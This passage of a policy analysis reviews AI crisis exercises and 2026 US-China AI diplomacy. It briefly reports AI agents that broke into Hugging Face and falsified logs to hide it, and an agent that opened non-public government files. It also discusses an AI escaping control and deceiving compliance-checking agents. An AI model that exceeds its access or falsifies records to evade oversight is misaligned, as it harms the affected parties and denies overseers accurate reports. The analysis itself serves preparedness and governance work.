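The phases may also be hard to tell apart, since AGI might not arrive in one identifiable step or in a way that outsiders can see. A promise to stop when either side reaches AGI is nearly useless if the parties can't agree that it has happened. CNAS wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. Negotiators could use such measurements to define a limit by computing power or test results, although each side would still have to believe the other's figures.

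China may not want AGI as much as these scenarios assume. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. If so, China might be more willing than Americans expect to promise not to build AGI, but the promise would be worth less to Washington because China was not trying very hard to build it. An American attack on China's AGI programme could persuade Beijing to give AGI higher priority.

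### Viral Uplift: when the capability has spread

A deal with China removes less of the danger when many others are seeking the same capability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. The participants included senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

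Their advice depended partly on whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". If AI mostly helps people who already have laboratories and training, governments can concentrate on a fairly small number of programmes and suppliers. If it lets people without either make a pandemic virus, the old controls on expertise matter much less, and it is harder to say who would need to join an agreement.

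Participants also had to judge whether restricting AI models would work better than focusing on particular threat actors. A government can require AI companies to withhold dangerous abilities or limit who may use a model. This covers users the government has never heard of, but it hinders legitimate research and doesn't affect copies that others already have. Pursuing particular actors interferes less with science and business but requires the government to know who they are.

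Restricting models and pursuing threat actors call for different international deals. To restrict models, the United States would need similar rules in every country with capable developers, above all China, because a group that an American company turned away could otherwise use a Chinese model. To pursue threat actors, governments could begin by sharing intelligence such as names and suspicious purchases, which a small group of countries can do without a treaty. Officials in the European exercises described by Shamir and colleagues faced a version of this choice when they considered whether to share threat intelligence even with potential adversaries.

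ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a third-party summary of RAND's report, states that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible and that participants consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better threat detection. RAND's own summary is more cautious about containment. It says the advice depended partly on a judgement about whether to restrict models or target actors. But Shenk and colleagues do report that participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful no matter who had made the virus.

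Participants also proposed other capabilities, including more intelligence and counterintelligence, and monitoring of how the technology spreads. The key takeaways don't mention a treaty or a pause, though some participants may have suggested one. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Players who knew this history had good reason to trust vaccines and early warning more than another treaty.

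A deal between Washington and Beijing could still be worth having if it also aimed to reduce the risk from others. If ten states and groups had the capability, and each had a 5% chance of causing a pandemic in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. If the United States and China were two of the ten and eliminated their own risk, the chance would fall only to about 34%. If they also worked together to halve the risk from each of the other eight, it would fall to about 18%.

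| Arrangement between the United States and China | Chance of a pandemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Each makes itself perfectly safe | 34% |
| They also halve the risk from each of the others | 18% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why RAND's game-theory paper connects shared dangers with nonproliferation. Once a capability has spread, two great powers gain more from jointly monitoring and obstructing others than from restraining themselves. This cooperation would require less trust in some ways, since neither would have to give up any lead it has over the other. But they would have to share intelligence about groups and governments that one of them may be protecting.

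Participants also debated what an opponent would have to do before the United States retaliated, and how far the retaliation would go. Deterrence works best against a state that has something to lose and expects to be identified. A small group may have no territory to threaten, and a virus is harder to trace to its maker than a missile is to its launch site.

Fear of retaliation may make a government handle its viruses more carefully, but once one has escaped by accident, as one does in the scenario, the same fear gives the government a reason to hide it. That would delay the early warning that participants wanted most. An agreement to help a country that reported its own accident, and to limit the penalties it faced, might save more lives than a threat, but it would be hard to offer to a government that was developing the virus as a weapon.

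## Exercises with allied governments: Canada in 2025, Europe in 2026

An American president in these exercises can offer chips, threaten sabotage or try to stop a leading AI company. Most governments can do none of this, and they would have to live with whatever the United States and China agreed, or with their failure to agree. One exercise in Canada and three in Europe give some idea of what officials from such governments want from other countries. The published accounts don't mention anyone playing foreign governments, so the participants could only recommend deals, not negotiate them.

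### Seven futures in Ottawa

CIGI and the Privy Council Office held their exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance, then discussed in groups what the world might look like in 2030 and what governments should do about it. RAND's format instead takes a leader through a crisis in two turns.

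Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote the report, built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and whether the frontier has many developers, two or one. With five possible speeds, this gives 30 combinations. They mostly chose extreme combinations, which they thought governments had neglected. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included that possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

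| Situation in 2030 | International measures that participants discussed |
|---|---|
| AI has stopped improving but spreads widely | Information-sharing among allies, common ways to evaluate AI |
| AI is just short of AGI | Cooperation across jurisdictions, with verification |
| Several companies each control a superintelligence | Agreements in advance on possible nationalisation |
| Two rival states each control one | Diplomatic channels, information-sharing, verification, careful export controls |
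| Only the United States has one | Agreements made before superintelligence exists, new international bodies, sanctions on its controller |
| Only China has one | Joint pressure from other countries for safe terms of use |
| A superintelligence has escaped control | Agreements to prevent this, with verification |

A country like Canada probably has the most to contribute in the second situation, where AI is just short of AGI. According to the background paper, a country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its competitors, while one that adopts it too quickly makes its critical systems fragile and gradually takes decisions out of human hands. Because its competitors face the same pressures, a country may be unable to keep its adoption at a sensible level unless they accept similar limits. Such an agreement would be a mutual pause on using AI rather than developing it. Every country uses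 AI, so Canada could be a full party, although inspectors would have to examine ministries and companies as well as data centres.

RAND's games about economic disruption included players from the United States, Europe and Asia. Drawing on these games, Smith and colleagues recommend that countries coordinate on AI taxation and trade so that capital doesn't move to the country with the lightest rules.

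The group that discussed two state-controlled superintelligences compared the situation to the Cold War. Its members worried that a government might attack because it had misjudged whether it was ahead, so they wanted the rivals to exchange information through dedicated channels. They thought export controls would be necessary but could worsen tensions if governments handled them badly.

### When one country has already won

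The two groups that imagined a single superintelligence had far fewer workable options. If the United States had it, participants considered nuclear war the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap in power became too large. They suggested sanctions on whoever controlled the system, and even a "new UN", but sanctions would hardly matter because in this scenario the controller is effectively all-powerful compared with everyone else. Any agreement would have to be made before the superintelligence existed, so the group's proposal for "pre-ASI agreements" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) looks like the most useful on its list.

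Verification would still be a problem. The group considered a country that signs an agreement with its adversary, pretends to destroy its superintelligence and keeps using it in secret. Nobody in the discussion seems to have found a way to rule this out.

Some participants who imagined a Chinese superintelligence called it the worst possible outcome. They regarded the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some participants thought the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI".

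That is a candid description of having no leverage, and events in 2026 suggest that relying on goodwill is risky. The US government demanded that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, keep its newest Fable model from foreigners and from anyone outside the United States, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. The demand came two days after Europe 2031 was published, a fictional scenario in which Europe lacks the computing power to run key systems on its own. In its last chapter, Washington forces Europe to give up ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines and one of the few assets Europeans could bargain with over AI.

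Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest a different kind of protection, putting the most powerful AI under an international organisation that includes rival military powers. Each power could threaten the others with retaliation if anyone tried to seize the system. They argue that even citizens of established democracies might be safer this way, because domestic checks may not hold against a faction that controls both the army and a superintelligence. Canada would gain a voice it otherwise lacks. But the United States would have to share its most valuable technology with China, which it has least reason to do if it expects to win the AI race.

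The group that discussed an uncontrolled superintelligence put prevention first. Participants wanted agreements with third-party audits and monitoring that would continue "even in times of conflict". Several suggested that simpler AI agents could check compliance, so that the agreement wouldn't depend on goodwill between enemies. But both sides would have to trust whoever trained the agents, and a more capable AI might deceive the agents.

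### What CIGI asks governments to do

CIGI mainly recommends that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. The authors argue that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5%. They divide possible measures into "no regrets", which would help in most or all futures, and "necessary bets", which would prevent the worst outcome in a particular future. The no-regrets measures include building a shared understanding of AI's dangers with rival powers, monitoring incidents, and creating protocols for a coordinated emergency response. The necessary bets include an international agreement that can enforce a moratorium on superintelligence.

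CIGI recommends starting on both kinds, because there may be no time to build a monitoring system or negotiate a moratorium once the need is obvious. A cautious government would instead carry out the first kind and only plan the second. CIGI deliberately ignored whether its proposals are politically feasible today, noting that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all quickly changed what governments were willing to do.

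The report's most ambitious recommendation is a worldwide pause on developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Scientists would help define the capability level above which developers need permission, and citizens would have a say in how much risk is acceptable. The executive summary lists this among the recommendations that participants raised, but the account of their discussions contains nothing quite so definite, and CIGI notes that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone who attended. The recommendation is therefore weak evidence that Canadian security officials want a global pause.

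CIGI also recommends arms control between the leading AI powers and asks them to consider protocols for "scaled and predictable" sabotage and retaliation. It cites a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that rivals should deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. With such protocols, each side would know roughly what response to expect, so a limited cyberattack on a data centre would not look like the start of a war. In the closing session, one participant said that mutual assured destruction without discussion "is just mutual destruction". So even a government that prefers deterrence to a treaty needs to talk to its rival.

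Most of this depends on the United States and China. If they refuse to cooperate, CIGI wants other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later. Smaller countries could, for instance, agree on definitions, tests and inspection procedures. This would save time in a crisis, but it wouldn't restrain anyone in the meantime. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states have joined it, but the United States, China and Russia have not. A similar AI treaty would leave out nearly all the developers that matter.

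The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, argues that not building AGI is a reason to plan for it, in response to Canadians who ask why a country that won't build it should do so. Such a country can't decide how safe AGI will be or who may use it, so it arguably needs agreements with other countries more than the builders do. The network also reports that more than 30 members of parliament and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority.

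In the closing session, one participant said the riskiest futures were those where the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. In its summary of the day, CIGI favours distributed control, but it also wants to limit the spread of AI that could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. The two aims conflict when a dangerous model becomes available to everyone, as happened in the European exercises.

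### A national champion goes wrong

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies advanced AI) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed one scenario and ran it in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a two-turn Day After exercise. In the scenario, criminals use a powerful AI model to carry out cyberattacks. It is not about a race to AGI.

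In the first turn, criminals are exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, on a large scale. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Shamir and colleagues report that to act against the company, the government had to admit a failure of oversight and accept the political and economic damage of undermining a strategic asset.

The officials also couldn't test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. Without clear triggers for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

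Still, the government has some power over the company because it can attach conditions to funding and public contracts, and demand information in return. Proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems to find their weaknesses.

A foreign government would have much less influence. Suppose FlowGPT is French and criminals use it against German hospitals. Germany would then need France to act against its own champion, which would hurt France more than Germany. The two could promise in advance that each will restrain its own developer when the other is under attack. Each would give up some freedom to protect its industry in exchange for the other's help during an attack. The published summary doesn't mention such a deal, but it would address a problem that all three cabinets faced.

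### An open-weight rival

The second turn introduces an open-weight competitor with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and the developer can't recall copies or cut off users. The cabinet has lost the leverage it had in the first turn. If it restricts FlowGPT, criminals can switch to the competitor, while legitimate customers lose a useful product and the national champion loses business.

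A one-sided pause in AI development has the same weakness. The exercise makes this especially clear because, by the time the rival appeared, the players had already struggled to decide whether to act against the champion.

The threat is plausible. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French organisation that promotes international cooperation, reports that criminals and state-linked groups are trying to use both proprietary and open-weight models throughout their attacks.

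An international agreement could do little about copies of an open-weight model that criminals already have. It could require tests before the developer releases its next one and help police in different countries pursue the attackers, but the developer's home government would have to join. The cabinets therefore had good reason to spend time on protecting critical infrastructure.

### Whom to warn

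Officials also had to decide who should receive threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how they do it and which weaknesses they exploit. They debated whether to restrict it to small networks of trusted countries or to share it broadly, including with potential adversaries. Shamir and colleagues don't indicate in their summary which side had more support.

Secrecy has advantages. A detailed warning may reveal how a government learned about an attack, or describe a software flaw that the recipient could exploit before others repair it. Some governments may also protect the criminals. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) recalls that Russia-based cybercriminals crippled the computer systems of Ireland's health service in 2021. Investigators in such a case have to ask whether Moscow would help catch the attackers or warn them.

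On the other hand, criminals operate across alliances. An adversary's engineers may have seen the attack first, and computers in its territory may be carrying it out without its government's knowledge. A European state also funded the FlowGPT model, so an adversary attacked with it might suspect that state of ordering the attack. A quick warning could prevent this kind of mistaken attribution, which worried RAND's Robot Insurgency groups and led them to ask for a back channel to Beijing.

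The second turn strengthens the argument for sharing broadly. While only one company runs the dangerous model, its home government and a few partners can do a lot by themselves. Once anyone can run a copy, attackers may operate from almost any country, and a small network of allies sees only part of the problem.

A government could share different kinds of intelligence with different countries. It could send everyone software fixes and warnings about imminent attacks, exchange technical traces with countries that send some back, and reveal its sources only to its closest partners. Even sharing a fix carries some risk, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. But withholding the fix leaves many users exposed. Officials would find it much easier to agree on these categories beforehand than to argue over each document during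 an attack.

Allies also need such rules among themselves. In RAND's Societal Warfare games, about a Chinese influence campaign, Smith and colleagues found that coordination with allies was essential but the mechanisms for it were lacking. They recommend joint attribution, in which several governments together establish who was responsible. A joint finding would be harder for the accused state to dismiss than an American accusation, but the governments would first have to share enough of their evidence with one another to agree.

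### Frameworks that can start quickly

The European officials needed international cooperation because the models and their risks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Each session included only one cabinet, so it could not time real bargaining between governments, but the finding that negotiations were too slow is still plausible. If attacks doubled every week (an invented rate), they would grow 16-fold during four weeks of talks, compared with about a third if an agreement took effect in three days.

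Participants therefore wanted multilateral governance frameworks that could take effect quickly. Governments would negotiate the difficult questions in calm times, and in an emergency they would only have to confirm that the agreed conditions had been met.

To do that, they need a trigger. Shamir and colleagues' participants wanted agreed thresholds for escalation within a country, and an international framework would need them even more, because a government that wants to protect its champion has a reason to deny that there is a crisis. A good trigger would be something every member can observe, such as hospitals going offline in two countries on the same day.

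Members also have to agree on who can activate the framework. Suppose each of 27 governments has a 2% chance of wrongly declaring an emergency during a scare. If any one of them can activate the framework, it will start needlessly in about 42% of such scares. If two governments must independently declare an emergency, the figure falls to about 10%, though the response to a real attack may be slower. This works only if the second government has its own evidence, because a single false report could otherwise persuade both.

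Governments need reporting rules at home before they have information to share. Participants wanted companies to provide information in a structured way and independent experts to test models. Smaller countries could pool their experts or agree to accept one another's tests. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to have a strategy for real-time monitoring, invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models. This dependence matters because it might be hard to get information from an American developer under a European framework if Washington objected.

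The members would also have to decide what happens once the framework is active. Each government needs legal authority to restrict a model or order a company to hand over records, and may have to pass a law to get it. The country whose company loses business may want compensation from the others. Without compensation, it could sign the framework and then find reasons not to apply it. If the members plan to warn potential adversaries, they have to decide who will send the warnings and what to leave out.

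Governments already rehearse some of this cooperation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and international participants, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA used them to look for information that the participants could usefully share and to help develop a playbook for working together. In the second exercise, it tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. This is a sensible way to develop an emergency framework because players are likely to find gaps that the drafters missed.

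NATO could test one on a larger scale. About 1,800 people from 29 member states and five partner countries took part in its seven-day Cyber Coalition exercise in 2026. National teams defended digital versions of their own countries and had lawyers on hand to deal with international cooperation. The Irish Times found AI's role in the exercise oddly minor.

The FlowGPT scenario would suit an exercise of this kind. German, Dutch and French teams could play it at the same time, with the model based in one country and harming the other two. They would have to ask each other for help, decide what to reveal and agree on when to restrict the model. Organisers could run it once with a framework in place and once without, and measure how much time the framework saved.

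## What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026, compared with what players asked for

Officials in the European exercises wanted governments to settle the difficult questions before an emergency. In 2026 the United States and China began to do this, though they have mostly agreed to talk. They promised an emergency channel and a regular dialogue, and their presidents reached an unwritten understanding on military AI.

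### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI was on the agenda again when Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, an interview published by the Brookings Institution think tank, Hass and Chan say Treasury officials had signalled that the leaders would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". This is a relatively easy subject for rivals because neither has to accuse the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the emerging AI talks among the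 summit's most important results.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. When *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the meeting the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an incident channel and a dialogue.

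The two governments reached an agreement in five days because they left nearly all the details for later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes slightly different accounts from each side. The White House said the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council said they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both said they had agreed to set up the incident channel, so neither claimed that it was already working.

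Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. Beijing kept writing "AI", although its foreign ministry said it respected Trump's switch, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference hardly matters as long as Washington uses SI for all AI, but a later administration could take "super intelligence" literally and argue that it had only promised to report incidents involving systems far beyond human ability.

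Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had still changed since before the September summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

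Bessent had expected the November exchange to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither Global Times nor KJZZ mentions a separate session of the new dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have been the whole exchange.

### Who would call whom

Of the players' requests, the one for emergency contact has come closest to being met. All four Robot Insurgency groups asked for a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, and RAND published their request 11 months before the two governments promised a channel. None of the accounts of the agreement cited here links it to a tabletop exercise, and real incidents are a more obvious explanation. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July and tried to hide their activity by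 falsifying logs.

Bessent wants Washington and Beijing to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Robot Insurgency players, by contrast, needed to ask China whether it was behind an attack. The agreed wording covers "incidents" in general, so either government could also use the channel to ask questions, but a government that has promised only to give warnings can more easily ignore those questions.

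By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the talks so far, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both deal mainly with economic policy. They can reach their presidents quickly, but they can't diagnose a rogue agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. The connection to trade is also risky, because the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and an emergency line should keep working if the trade talks collapse.

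The governments also have to define what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A stolen model would be awkward to report because the other government might have stolen it.

The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings but many more of them, and each might reveal a weakness in a company's systems. Chan's would produce fewer calls, but the call about the hospital would come only after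 it had shut down. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks and have both leaders told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command.

Even a quick call may not be convincing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A guilty government would also call it an accident, so the caller would need evidence, such as records of what the agent did and proof that its developer was shutting it down. But the Hugging Face agents falsified the records that an investigator would want to show. Sharing evidence would also reveal information about the government's systems to a rival, so Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

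### A warning that took months

A 2026 incident in Australia gives some idea of how long a warning can take. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, which VOA describes as a health data portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore took at least a month, and possibly three, to discover what its agent had done. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the Australian government found out. A hotline between governments could not have shortened the first delay, because no official had anything to report. It might have shortened the second, but only if OpenAI had been required to tell a government as soon as it knew. Triolo argues that the United States and China first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

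The government in Robot Insurgency needs only a week to identify the attackers, because everyone is looking for them. The agent in Australia opened some files and caused no damage. An incident like this is less dangerous, but it may stay hidden for longer, and a rival that eventually discovered it might suspect espionage. It would probably meet Triolo's threshold for an alert but not Chan's.

The case is not a test of a channel between states. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to think that Washington had ordered the intrusion, and no armed forces were moving. If the files had been Chinese, the US government would have had to decide how much to tell a rival, and Chinese officials whether to believe it. Those decisions could add to the delay, though fear of a military response could also make everybody work faster.

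### Human control of military AI

Players in these exercises asked much less often for the kind of understanding on military AI reached in November. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

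However, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Beijing may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or to a general principle that he then applied to the military.

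Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve an entire operation once. A single approval would satisfy the wording and still let software choose every target. Approval of each strike would be a real restriction, but the other side couldn't easily check it. Even an officer's own government would struggle to tell whether he weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He added that China's army wants AI because it speeds up decisions.

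An unwritten understanding also depends heavily on the people who reached it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and an analyst quoted by CNA thought this made Trump less able to deliver what he promised. Agreements in Intelligence Rising often suffered when a new American president took over, even though the players had usually settled the terms.

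### No offer of a pause

Neither government has publicly proposed a mutual pause. Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

His argument is against a unilateral pause. The United States could test whether he is right by offering China a mutual one. Bessent could have asked Chinese officials about this when he met them 12 days later, which players in a single-government exercise cannot do.

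China hasn't made an offer either. Xi's call for human control sets a goal for AI but doesn't limit what anyone may build. Chan thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead, but considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

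If both governments expect to do well in the race, their combined demands may exceed 100% of the benefits of AI. In the invented example used for the AI Futures Project's games, a president who gives the United States a 90% chance of winning and sees no danger in the technology wants at least 90% of the benefits before he will stop. If Chinese leaders saw the danger but put their own chance of winning at 30% instead of 10%, they would want about 22%. Together they would want 112%, so no deal could satisfy both. If the president also took the danger seriously, he would settle for about 66%, and the total would fall to 88%. Fear of the technology could therefore make a pause possible even if both sides remained overconfident about the race.

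Some American politicians want a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so his joint guardrails are unlikely to include a pause.

The Center for American Progress suggests a more modest step: the two governments would define in advance what kind of security threat from frontier AI should lead them to slow down. Neither would give up anything now, and they would not have to start negotiating when one of them was about to win, which is when talks usually failed in Intelligence Rising. But as with the triggers for a European emergency framework, a government with something to lose might deny that the threat met the definition.

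### Chips for safety

Few accounts of the exercises mention anyone trading chips for restraint. Such a trade, often called "chips for safety" in the policy debate, could proceed in small steps. For example, Washington could license one batch of chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them, and license the next only if the inspections took place. Neither side would need to trust the other much at first, and the inspectors would gain some practice before anyone relied on them to enforce a pause.

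The US government kept export controls out of the September talks, so it has not tested this idea. In November, Trump said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could accept selling none.

Offering China older chips may win few concessions. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind. If they are that far behind, the low orders suggest that Beijing values independence from American suppliers more than the extra computing power. Better chips might tempt China, but Trump has ruled out selling them for now. He told Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. If Beijing expects to get them anyway, a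 deal today would only let it have them sooner.

The United States can't take back chips it has sold, but it could rent out computing power instead. A data centre outside China could serve Chinese customers, record their usage, and cut them off if their government refused an inspection. But on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted this kind of remote access, which would be the easiest kind to withdraw. Washington could later offer to relax the rule in return for a concession, though Bessent presented it as a way to put proper restrictions in place.

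Trading chips for safety would also tie AI safety to one of the worst disputes between the two countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule. Two days after its release, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, and the next day they talked about AI risks. There was no mention of chips in China's account of the meeting. If the incident channel had depended on chip sales, the new rule might have ended it. This is only one episode, and both presidents had other reasons to want a friendly summit, but it supports keeping emergency contact separate from trade. A pause would be a much bigger concession for China than emergency contact, so the United States would probably have to offer something valuable in return.

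American politics makes that harder. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and Lutnick has faced growing scrutiny over advanced chip exports. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although it was formally a Commerce Department rule. Bessent's department, which leads the AI talks with China, therefore also helps decide which chips China gets. He is well placed to offer a trade but has shown no sign of wanting one.

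### Preparing for a larger deal

The Asia Society, a New York-based organisation that works on relations with Asia, doubts that political will is enough. It argues in its roadmap that the governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests, and authorise next steps. Without them, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in the United States, where many senior officials leave when a new president arrives. RAND's players repeatedly encountered the same lack of capable agencies when they asked who could verify a company's claim to have built AGI or decide which systems to disconnect.

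RAND has also studied how the United States could prepare for cooperation with China that it may not want yet. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a public discussion page on Society Speaks, briefly describes RAND's paper. The paper starts from the premise that keeping open the option of working with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. The description doesn't mention exercises as a source of these ideas.

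The opposing view, which the page puts to a vote, is that relying on China could undermine America's competitive advantages. This objection is stronger against a chip deal or a pause than against planning. American officials could draft a procedure for a joint response to a rogue agent and decide which records they would be willing to show. If they kept the draft private, they would lose nothing to China. But Chinese officials would have to see it eventually, and they might reject the first item.

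## How far an exercise is evidence about real bargaining

In September 2026 the United States and China promised an incident channel like the one players had asked for, but one match doesn't make exercises a reliable guide to what governments will agree to. Anyone who knew that Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, could have suggested an AI version without playing a game.

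Most organisers don't claim to predict anything. RAND's stated aim is preparedness, and Shamir and colleagues present the results of the European sessions as priorities for crisis preparation, such as gathering evidence about AI capabilities in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise, though they also consider it useful for exploring plausible futures. An exercise can serve any of these purposes even if nothing in its scenario ever happens. If a group discovers that nobody knows which computer systems to disconnect, it has learned something true about its own government, regardless of how China would really have acted.

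Preparedness is a good reason to run the exercises, but if that is the aim, readers shouldn't treat the results as evidence of what Beijing would accept or how often rivals reach agreement.

### An absent or imagined China

A single-government exercise imitates a White House meeting fairly realistically, because the president's real advisers also meet without anyone from China in the room. It can therefore be evidence about one side of a bargain. If group after group of American officials refused to offer chips, a chip deal would be unlikely whatever Beijing wanted. But the exercise leaves out most of bargaining, because real advisers eventually get an answer from Beijing and have to adjust their offer to it.

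Adding a Chinese team makes an exercise better evidence about real bargaining only to the extent that its players know about China. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States and none in China, although eight were fully remote. The facilitators report that players became more confident in portraying different actors over the years, but concede that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate.

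Georgia Tech describes a simulation in which AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, causing confusion and economic instability around the world. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he could not have predicted this. That is a good argument for having someone else play China, since he would not have scripted this decision himself. But the player may have been remembering 2020. The real Chinese government dropped its lockdowns in December 2022, soon after widespread protests, and might hesitate to repeat them.

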